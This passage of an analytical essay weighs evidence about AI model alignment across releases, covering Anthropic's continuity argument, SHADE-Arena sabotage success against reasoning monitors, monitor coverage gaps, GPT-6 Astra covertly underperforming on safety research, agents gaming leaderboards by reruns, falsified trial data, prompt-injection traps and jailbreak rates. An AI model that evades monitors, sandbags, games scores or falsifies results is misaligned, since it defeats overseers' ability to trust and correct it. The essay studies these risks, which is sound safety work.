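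These results are compatible with Anthropic's belief that the final version behaves much better than the early snapshots. Post-training may have strengthened the tendency to overdo things, and the environments Anthropic added later may have partly reversed this. But the comparison includes no intermediate version, so it can't show how much difference the later training made.

Anthropic then looked for changes inside the model that could explain the shift, and mostly failed to find them. It studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond roughly to a concept, such as risky code or concealment. A feature that encouraged a behaviour at one stage of training could have a different effect at another, and changes in how active a feature was did not clearly match its effect on behaviour.

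One experiment shows why such measurements are hard to interpret. An early version had searched for credentials it was not supposed to have. When Anthropic weakened a feature related to unsafe code, the model stopped searching, apparently because it no longer considered doing so. When Anthropic strengthened the same feature enough, the model also stopped, but it refused, saying the search was unsafe. In some other cases, strengthening a similar feature slightly made the bad action more likely, and strengthening it further made the action less likely. A later version with a weaker "rule-breaking" signal may therefore be less inclined to break rules, or worse at recognising when it is breaking them.

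Anthropic had more success with the much simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour. In some cases it found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour. A developer can remove such examples and train the model again. If the behaviour then disappears, that is much better evidence of removal than a lower reading from an internal detector.

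### Fixes that held on unseen tests

A held-out test, which plays no part in training or in choosing a checkpoint, is a direct check on whether a developer has merely trained its model to pass the tests it used. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used held-out tests on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents trained small open models for about 30 minutes per attempt on one graphics processor.

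For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents tried to improve the score on three to five tests at once. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the appropriate root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This meant the agents couldn't make up for a test they had failed to improve on by doing very well on the others. The agents never saw the questions in these tests and didn't know that a further test existed.

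For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the method that ranked first on the agents' own tests also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. For each kind, Chen and colleagues then chose one of the leading methods by its held-out score and tried it in an automated audit of conversations lasting up to five turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every kind of misbehaviour. The audit is better evidence for these methods than the held-out test, which had helped to choose them. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

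When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. This would happen if a model had learned to behave well only in situations close to its training. The result suggests that developers should be suspicious of a fix they have checked on only one test.

The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human ideas. But they had improved their method over many attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas. The 85% is also the best result from roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues point out that picking the highest of so many noisy results biases the figure upwards.

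Repeated testing can make a model appear to improve even when nothing about it has changed, and some of the agents discovered this for themselves. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the flagged methods was among those the study reported.

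In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to raise the alignment audit score of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, and it needed only about 2,400 training examples. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score itself, this result is much weaker evidence of a general change than the held-out results for the small models.

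Anthropic has better evidence about a large model from a test it built after the fact. While investigating the four incidents, it had identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing with its task. Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios to provoke this and ran each five times on saved checkpoints of Claude Opus 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score was about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning, 1.9 in the middle and 1.7 near the end. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely while it trained Opus 5, so it is unlikely to have kept adjusting the model until it passed. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment environments to the training reduced biased reasoning on this test.

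Sixty runs per checkpoint are too few to rule out rare failures, and the model might have recognised that the scenarios were simulated. But if a model improves on a test nobody had thought of during its training, it has probably learned something more general than how to pass the tests it was given.

Such a change may not last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often continue that kind of training after fixing a problem, and it can reward the same shortcuts they just trained the model to avoid.

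## Can the good record of earlier models vouch for a more capable one?

A repair that holds in one model is weak evidence about the next, because the next model has its own training run. When Anthropic assesses a new model, it also considers the models it has already released. It set out this continuity argument in an appendix to its pilot report on sabotage risk, where it compared Claude Opus 4 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview includes a shorter version.

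Both versions rest on three premises:

1. The earlier models could not have hidden dangerous goals through very heavy use.
2. Nobody saw any sign of such goals.
3. Anthropic made the new model in much the same way.

If all three are true, Anthropic's way of making models probably doesn't produce dangerous goals, and the new model probably has none.

The 2025 version is broader. Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 to the public and used it widely for programming on its own research systems. Its staff and independent researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for misaligned aims in the model, and nobody had seen it make a viable attempt at sabotage. This partly reassured Anthropic that Opus 4 was unlikely to scheme well enough to get past every safeguard without slipping up somewhere in testing, or to reason in a code that people couldn't read. It also partly reassured Anthropic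 that Opus 4's behaviour would probably not change much between testing and release, because the behaviour of earlier models hadn't. Finally, it gave Anthropic more reason to trust Sonnet 3.7 as a grader of Opus 4's tests.

The expectation about release held, with one exception. Before release, Opus 4 had usually pushed back when a simulated user described a delusion. Anthropic later found that if the user kept insisting, the model often gave way and became encouraging. Anthropic did not consider this relevant to sabotage, but had missed the problem because it appeared late in long conversations. A year later, tests also missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview, which occurred in long sessions.

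### What the older models could not do

A model that hid its goals perfectly would leave the same clean record as a model with no such goals. The record is therefore useful only if the older models were unable to hide their goals.

In 2025, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 made obvious mistakes on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it couldn't reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks even when told to. By April 2026, Anthropic had largely given up the first claim. It believed that Mythos Preview might manage every task in its sabotage scenarios if the model had enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. It still claimed that the model could not do such tasks secretly and get them right the first time.

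The main evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a monitor. Anthropic published these success rates for the older pair of models:

| Conditions | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the model's reasoning | 11% | 0% |
| The model can make private notes | 16% | 26% |
| The model has neither extended reasoning nor private notes | 11% | 17% |

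Opus 4 was the better saboteur when the monitor couldn't read its reasoning or when it didn't use extended reasoning. But when the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task there, sometimes while noting that it was important not to mention it. Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4 depended heavily on this weakness.

Mythos Preview has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree. It completed side tasks undetected in about 3.8% of the transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic wrote that no earlier model had done this. That seems to conflict with the 11% for Sonnet 3.7, unless the two reports used different monitors or the later one counted only unusually long reasoning. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of success, the model tried just one, and completed it undetected about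 35% of the time. The same instruction made it less successful on a second, unpublished test.

Hiding a plan should be difficult for today's models because they do their step-by-step thinking in text. A model can still take into account something it leaves out of that text, but only in the limited computation it performs for each word. A complicated plan needs more than that, so a model that keeps the plan out of its reasoning will carry it out badly. To check for hidden codes, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. The argument that hidden planning is difficult is good for elaborate schemes but much weaker for simple ones. Doing slightly sloppy work on a project the model dislikes takes hardly any planning, and Anthropic admits that such work could look like innocent error.

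The tests could also mislead in two ways. The secret is in the model's instructions, which probably makes it harder to hide than a goal acquired in training. Mythos Preview can also probably recognise these tests, and a model with something to hide might deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because the model's scores on the side tasks fit the trend across earlier models. To fake that, Mythos Preview would have had to aim for a score only slightly better than its predecessor's.

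Even if every older model was unable to hide, it gets harder to assume the same of newer ones. Mythos Preview's good behaviour can support the case for its successors only if Mythos Preview was also unable to hide. Once Anthropic releases a model that might be able to hide, the argument has to rely on the last model that could not, and each new release will be further from that model.

Anthropic also considers the possibility that its models have dangerous goals but have not yet found a situation worth acting in. It mentioned this only in a footnote in 2025, but discussed it in the main text in April 2026, describing a model that does nothing noticeable for many months after release because it cannot risk getting caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for any model up to Opus 4.6, because it expects that less competent models would have tried something similar first and failed visibly.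 This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the self-control needed to wait improves gradually from one release to the next.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

It is not enough that the older models were bad at hiding. Somebody also had to be watching. In the first week that Anthropic's staff used Opus 4, Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 coding sessions, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. In a separate pilot test, a Sonnet 3.7 monitor caught 50% of a set of synthetic attacks. If it did equally well on real sessions, and the researcher recognised everything it caught, a week without any serious case would put this upper limit on the rate:

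3 / (15,000 × 0.95 × 0.5) = about 1 in 2,400 sessions

The week's 15,000 sessions would almost certainly have revealed a bad goal that influenced most of what the model did. Anthropic calls this coherent misalignment, as opposed to context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. A model that turned harmful once in 10,000 sessions could easily have gone unnoticed that week. Later use added far more sessions, but the continuity argument will always be better evidence against coherent misalignment than against the context-dependent kind.

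Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes this premise in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August. He points to the evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems. By his account, the models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the attack on Hugging Face. He asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice something worse if it missed that.

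Anthropic's best reply is that these incidents happened during evaluations, which its main monitoring system mostly doesn't cover. Its argument depends on customer reports and on ordinary use inside the company, where coverage is much better. The company also keeps records of most evaluations, which is how it could find the incidents later. But this answers only part of the criticism. The models needed no skill at hiding to go unnoticed in those evaluations, because nobody was looking. The claim that "we would have seen warning signs" is true only where Anthropic had a monitor running.

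### What counts as the same way

Anthropic wrote that because of the large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, "we accord less overall weight to this continuity argument than we have previously". It gave three reasons for trusting the training process and listed the record of earlier models last, after its monitoring of training and its check that the training tasks did not reward seeking power. It still considered the argument valid if one focuses on the parts of model development that matter most for alignment.

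Anthropic withheld some of its explanation to protect its intellectual property. In 2025, it also withheld its estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into Sonnet 3.7. METR saw the full version of the 2025 report, but the public can't check how similar the models are.

The April update lists the ways Anthropic thinks a model could become misaligned, and each suggests a change that would break the continuity with earlier models. Training might directly reward a bad act, or reward a minor bad habit that grows into something worse. A pattern learned in pretraining might survive post-training. Training examples that are each harmless might together teach the wrong lesson. The model might already be deceiving its trainers and producing harmless-looking data on purpose.

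Several of these are more likely when a developer is trying to make a model more capable. For example, a developer that wants a model to work alone for days has to train it on longer tasks and reward it for planning ahead. Anthropic mentions the theoretical possibility that rewarding long-range planning could teach a model to seek power, even if every rewarded result was harmless. The pilot report describes a similar change that had already happened across the industry, from small amounts of training on human feedback to large amounts of training on tasks with automatically checked results. Anthropic wrote that this had made alignment harder, because such tasks can reward a model for doing something other than what it was told. A jump in capability is therefore often a sign that the developer has also changed how it trains the model.

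Small changes in training can also matter. Some early checkpoints of Opus 4 took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because the training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. Leaving something out can matter as much, as with the dataset missing from Opus 4's early training and the environments left out of Mythos 5's training.

A developer may not even know what it has changed. Anthropic tries not to reward models for how their reasoning looks, because that could teach them to keep bad thoughts out of it. METR's questions during its review of the pilot report revealed that people at Anthropic had misunderstood each other about whether training put pressure on the reasoning. It had put some on both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic changed its practice, but a technical error then gave the scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos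 Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In this respect Mythos Preview was trained the same way as those two older models, but that isn't reassuring, because the error may have made all three better at keeping secrets.

The most direct support for the similarity premise comes from experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models. It found that small modifications to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, so minor differences between releases probably won't produce it by accident. But the experiments used variants of Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic acknowledges that the much greater capability of Mythos Preview limits how far the result carries over. The premise also doesn't rule out misalignment caused by someone who deliberately corrupts the training data.

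### A small number of models

However many transcripts a developer collects, it has released only a limited number of models, and the continuity argument is about what the process does from one model to the next. Suppose a company has made ten models, all with clean records, and that a dangerous goal in any of them would certainly have come to light. If the process gives a share q of models a dangerous goal, the chance of ten clean records is:

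(1 − q)^10

If each model independently has a 26% chance of going wrong, the chance that all ten turn out clean is 5%. So ten clean models alone rule out only a process that goes wrong more than about a quarter of the time. If Anthropic would have noticed only half of the bad models, that limit rises to 52%. Most of its confidence must therefore come from its understanding of the training, with the record adding a modest amount.

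The calculation treats the models as independent, which they aren't. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Ten related models therefore provide less evidence about the process than ten separate trials would. But the relationship also makes the next model more likely to resemble the others, which helps as long as the traits passed on are good. According to footnotes in the April update, the chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and later models may have learned to do the same.

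### Why skills are different

A similar argument about capability is much stronger, but it uses tests of a stronger model to draw conclusions about weaker ones. If a very capable model cannot do something dangerous even when testers push it, a weaker model from the same family probably can't either. A developer can therefore test its strongest model thoroughly and apply the result to the weaker ones. The pilot report uses this reasoning when it limits its claims about the alignment audit to models at or below the capability of Opus 4. A weak model's failure doesn't show what a stronger one can do.

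Even in the favourable direction, the inference is only probable, because a model that is stronger overall can be weaker at particular skills. Opus 4 was worse than Sonnet 3.7 at keeping a secret out of its reasoning. In another test, an AI investigator tries to get a model to reveal a password over a long conversation. No recent Claude model could reliably resist, but Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic found this surprising and considered whether Mythos Preview was underperforming on purpose, but decided this was unlikely because the model did about as well as the others in most situations and failed mainly when the investigator attributed to it words it had not written.

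Propensities have no such ordering. A more capable model may behave better or worse than its predecessor, depending on what its training rewarded. The continuity argument uses the propensities of weaker models to predict those of a stronger one, so the argument about skills can't support it.

### Judging internal models by their likeness to released ones

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers two models that nobody outside the company can use. According to Mowshowitz, the report describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has no current plans to release it.

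That description matters because the size of the jump determines how much weight the continuity argument should get, and the size depends on the measure. On the report's general index of capability, Model 2 is a minor update. It is 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But it is well ahead of both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, which is the kind of work Anthropic would use it for. Model 2 scored 62.8% on that test, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

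Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage about Model 2 in which Anthropic also expresses less confidence in its measurements than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests on set tasks no longer register improvements. The passage seems to concern the automation of research rather than misalignment. But tests that can't register an improvement also can't show that it was small, which the continuity argument requires.

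The August report breaks the case for low risk into numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Two others are that pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from context-dependent hidden misalignment is low. Mowshowitz accepts the claim about pervasive misalignment, provided that Model 2 is like other Claude models. He is less impressed by the case on context-dependent misalignment, which he thinks mostly amounts to "our experience suggests this".

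He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Anthropic had argued in April that a narrow, arbitrary trigger will rarely coincide with a good opportunity to do harm, and that a model that is misaligned only now and then can't easily coordinate its actions over time. This argument works well for arbitrary triggers but fails if the opportunity is itself the trigger, and Anthropic conceded that triggers and opportunities might be correlated.

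The claim about covert capabilities supports much of the rest, and Anthropic admits that many of the other claims would fail if it were false. The record of earlier models and the tests of a new one both depend on it, so they are less independent than they appear. Suppose the record leaves a 2% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. If testing would expose such a goal 95% of the time, a model that passes has a remaining chance of 0.1%:

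(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) = 0.1%

If the model hides its goal well enough that testing would expose it only half the time, the figure is 1%. If Anthropic has underestimated how well its models can hide goals in general, the starting figure of 2% was also too low. These figures are invented, but a mistaken belief about how well models can hide would weaken both the starting estimate and the evidence from testing.

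In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. This applies the continuity argument consistently, because if earlier models' good behaviour is a reason to trust the next one, their bad behaviour must be a reason to trust it less. Mowshowitz thinks the reasoning is uncertain enough to justify the higher rating even if one accepts all of Anthropic's main claims.

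### A new tendency in GPT-6 Astra

A new model can have a tendency that its predecessor didn't show, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and 16% on those presented as capabilities work. According to Mowshowitz, the problem had not shown up in GPT-5.6 Sol.

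Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that Astra's underperformance was strategic, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model has a secret plan. It may simply treat such tasks as dubious and underperform instead of refusing openly. The continuity argument is about dangerous goals, and this behavior may not strictly involve one.

But the case does bear on the premise that models can't hide. In most of the sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. A model can do poor work without an elaborate plan, so Astra had no complex reasoning to hide. People found the problem because they used the model and were unhappy with the results, which is how Anthropic had predicted in April that serious underperformance in safety research would be discovered. It is unclear whether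 anyone would have noticed a shortfall half as large.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly to its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. But as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He argues that equal scores under those conditions mean OpenAI is losing ground. That goes a little further than the evidence, since a model can get better at recognising tests without behaving any worse outside them. But a clean result is weaker evidence about the newer model than about the older one.

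### The comparisons in Google's Gemini 4 report

Google published a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz judges the model relatively well aligned by everyday standards but criticises how the report compares it with its predecessors. Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and he accuses the company of choosing whichever made Argon look better. He considers the comparison on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, the clearest case.

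Choosing which predecessor to compare a model with can make it look as if the model has improved. Suppose Argon and the two older models were equally good, and their scores differed only by chance. Argon would beat any one older model half the time, but it would beat at least one of the two two-thirds of the time. Over ten independent measures, the chance of Argon winning every comparison would rise from 0.1% against a single older model to 1.7% if Google could choose the older model for each measure. Winning all ten would still be good evidence of some improvement, but Google could not claim that Argon had improved on either particular model. Google may have had an innocent reason for changing the comparison, such as not having run every test on both older models. Publishing both models' results wherever they exist would settle the question.

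Argon also shows why the inability premise is still partly credible. Its reasoning is readable by default. When it has a motive, it can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Anthropic relies on the same trade-off for Mythos Preview. But Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models were, and Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Before using Argon's record to support its successor, a developer will have to establish how much of that record Argon produced while it believed it was being tested.

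## Are new releases safer than the models they replace?

Google could choose which older models to compare with Gemini 4 Argon. Several outside research groups have instead given an old release and its replacement the same tasks. Newer coding agents mostly did less harm in these comparisons, but the newer releases in two well-known product families behaved clearly worse than the older ones when researchers pressured them to meet a target.

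### Nine pairs with a target to meet

Li, Fung and colleagues introduced ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 invented jobs for AI agents, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and have since given the jobs to models from 2026. Typically, the agent can either admit that it has missed a target or break a rule to meet it. In one job, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 falsified the lab results of the other 25.

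Each job comes in two versions, one with an order to achieve the result and one with only an explanation of what depends on it, for up to 80 runs per model. Four AI models judged each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as intentional misconduct. In 96.5% of cases, at least three judges agreed on whether the run met that threshold, but no human checked their scores.

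Li and colleagues compared nine models with predecessors released in 2025:

| Older and newer model | Misconduct, older | Misconduct, newer | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
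| Kimi K2 (0905) and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

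Misconduct rose in four pairs and fell in five. Only two of the changes have intervals that exclude zero, and both are increases, in Grok and GPT. In GPT, the number of runs with misconduct rose from about 5 to 17. With nine comparisons, one or two can look significant by chance. After a rough correction for this, the rise in Grok is still clear and the rise in GPT is borderline.

The scoring may also slightly exaggerate both increases. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were two of the four judges, and Li and colleagues ignored each judge's scores for its own runs. Only three judges' scores therefore counted for each of these models, while all four apparently counted for their predecessors. If all four counted for both the new models and their predecessors, the increases would be 19.0 points for Grok and 11.2 for GPT.

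Some families look better on average severity, which fell by a statistically clear amount for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, and by more than half for GLM. The average includes runs that never reached the threshold for misconduct, so the drop could mean that the newer models broke rules less seriously or that they were less careless in those runs.

### Coding agents and safety traps

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent improvement. It contains 212 programming jobs, each with a safety trap. In some jobs, the user asks for something dangerous, such as making private files public, and in others, a document or tool that the agent consults contains a malicious instruction. Programs, rather than an AI judge, check whether the harm took place, for example by looking for a planted secret on the server that would receive it.

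Each risky job has a harmless version that requires similar work. A weak model can look safe because it never gets far enough to do damage, which would make a more capable successor look worse than it is. The researchers therefore counted a job only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts. They then gave the agent four attempts at the risky job and recorded harm if it occurred in any of them.

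Feng and colleagues also varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In all four harnesses they used for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, the share of jobs on which the model did harm was 6.7 to 10.0 percentage points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still did harm on more than half of the jobs in each harness. The improvement was much larger from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 and from Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B.

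Some settings changed along with the models. In one harness, the share of jobs with harm fell from 65.2% for Opus 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, to 28.7% for Opus 4.8, which used it. In a separate check on Opus 4.8 in that harness, harm occurred in 27% of individual runs without reasoning and 23% with it, although the researchers also changed how random the model's answers were. That difference is too small to explain most of the improvement between the two models. In another harness, GPT-5.6 Sol used less reasoning effort than GPT-5.5, so that comparison may understate the newer model's improvement.

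### Cases fixed and cases newly broken

An average failure rate cannot show whether the new model fails on the same jobs as the old one. Suppose an old model fails on 40 of 100 jobs and its successor fails on 30. The old model may have failed on all 30 of those jobs too, or it may have done 20 of them correctly. In the second case, a customer who relied on the old model for one of those 20 jobs is worse off.

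Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied this problem for accuracy. They call a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's successes that the new model loses:

negative flip rate = newly broken cases / all cases the old model handled correctly

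The same calculation works for safety if "correctly" means "without doing harm". Feng and colleagues published the figures needed to do it for two pairs of models. Each case in the table combines a job and a harness in which both models could do the job's harmless twin.

| Outcome | Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with both models | 388 | 176 |
| Harm with the older model only (fixed) | 310 | 227 |
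| Harm with the newer model only (newly broken) | 5 | 7 |
| Harm with neither | 109 | 309 |
| Total | 812 | 719 |

For Opus, the share of cases with harm fell from 56% to 25%. The newer model did harm in 7 of the 316 cases where the older one had been safe, a negative flip rate of 2.2%. The newer Qwen model did harm in 5 of the 114 cases where the older one had been safe, a rate of 4.4%. Someone who saw only the counts, 7 and 5, could easily conclude that the Qwen upgrade was safer for existing users.

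The middle two rows also show how strong the evidence of a change is. If two models were equally safe, each case that changed would be as likely to get better as to get worse. Li and colleagues give such counts for two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, though not for successive releases. In 10 runs only the larger model misbehaved, and in 4 only the smaller one did. Equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. The Opus split of 227 to 7 is far too uneven to be explained by chance, even allowing for many of the cases being the same job in different harnesses.

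A single newly broken case is weaker evidence. A model that does harm in 10% of its attempts at a job has a 34% chance of doing harm at least once in four attempts. Someone who tested that model twice, with four attempts each time, and treated the results as coming from two releases would label the job newly broken about 23% of the time, and fixed equally often. The seven broken Opus cases could therefore be due to chance, and a developer would need to repeat them many times to find out.

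The benchmark's design probably also kept the number of broken cases down. Feng and colleagues adjusted their jobs using a small older model, Qwen3.5-4B, and generally wanted jobs in which it did harm. This filled the benchmark with jobs that exposed an older generation's weaknesses and left fewer in which an older model was safe and a newer one could fail.

Sheng and Lu's results suggest that such failures are hard to predict. They tested updates of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The old model's confidence in its answers did not fully explain which questions the new model would start getting wrong, and no other signal worked best for every task and update. If safety failures behave similarly, rechecking the cases where the old model was unsure will miss some of the new failures.

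Breaking the average down by type of failure is an easier, though partial, remedy. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, analysed 380,800 programs written by 32 models from seven families. In every family, the newest generation wrote working, secure code more often than the first. But the newest models from Google and OpenAI did worse than their predecessors on certain memory and number-handling errors.

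They also measured the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that work and are secure. If the first share rises from 50% to 80% and the second from 30% to 60%, the gap stays at 20 points, but the proportion of working programs that are insecure falls from 40% to 25%. A report could accurately say either that the gap didn't narrow or that security improved greatly.

### Old attacks on new Gemma models

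*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied how easily an attacker could get harmful answers from four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search reworked harmful requests and kept the most successful version of each type. An AI judge then decided whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the success rate of the attacks that the search kept.

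| Type of request | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Overall, Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 was the hardest. But Gemma 4 appears to be much easier than Gemma 2 to exploit for misinformation. That comparison is uncertain because the result for Gemma 4 varied a lot between repetitions of the search.

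Mitra repeated the search only three times per model and warns that this is too few to show a statistically significant difference between any two of them. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three results for one model exceed all three for the other, two of those 20 divisions are equally extreme, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The comparisons of Gemma 3 with Gemma 2 and with Gemma 4 both reached that minimum. Mitra has withdrawn the p-values of about 0.03 in an earlier version of the study because they came from a software error.

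The judge's labels are also uncertain. A larger model reviewed 46 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed about 34 of them. Because the models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of other changes.

Mitra tried the attacks found for each generation on the other three, and few worked. Between 4.5% and 6.7% succeeded against Gemma 3, compared with 4.7% to 7.9% against Gemma 1. A developer who used only attacks found for other generations would have considered Gemma 3 about as safe as Gemma 1 and missed how vulnerable it was to attacks developed against it directly. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks, and Mitra's results suggest that the new attacks are more informative.

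### Why the answers differ

These studies measured different behaviours. An agent can become better at ignoring malicious instructions in a document and still falsify a result when its job seems to depend on it. The studies also compared different releases. GPT became worse on ODCV-Bench between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, then better on V3AST-Bench between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even together, these results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is safer than GPT-5.1, because neither benchmark included both models.

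The choice of tasks within a benchmark can matter as much. Two of the ODCV-Bench jobs require almost the same analysis of experimental data, but the current models committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A benchmark with more jobs like the journal submission could give a very different average, and might also rank an old model and its successor differently.

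The software around a model can affect safety more than a new generation does. In the V3AST-Bench tests, GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of jobs in a simple harness and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. Feng and colleagues trace some of the harm in Codex to its instructions to keep working until the task is complete. In one run, Kimi-K3 identified that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but cited those instructions as a reason to continue. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped.

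A new release also combines many changes, which may include the model's size, data, rewards and amount of reasoning. Two checkpoints from one training run may differ by only a few changes. Mitra suggests that adding image understanding to Gemma 3 might have disrupted its safety training, but acknowledges that other changes could explain the result equally well. But Gemma 4 also understands images, and it was the hardest to attack.

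Even where the two benchmarks agree, one of them may add little evidence. Claude Opus improved on both, but on ODCV-Bench it only went from one bad run to none.

### An update that people liked

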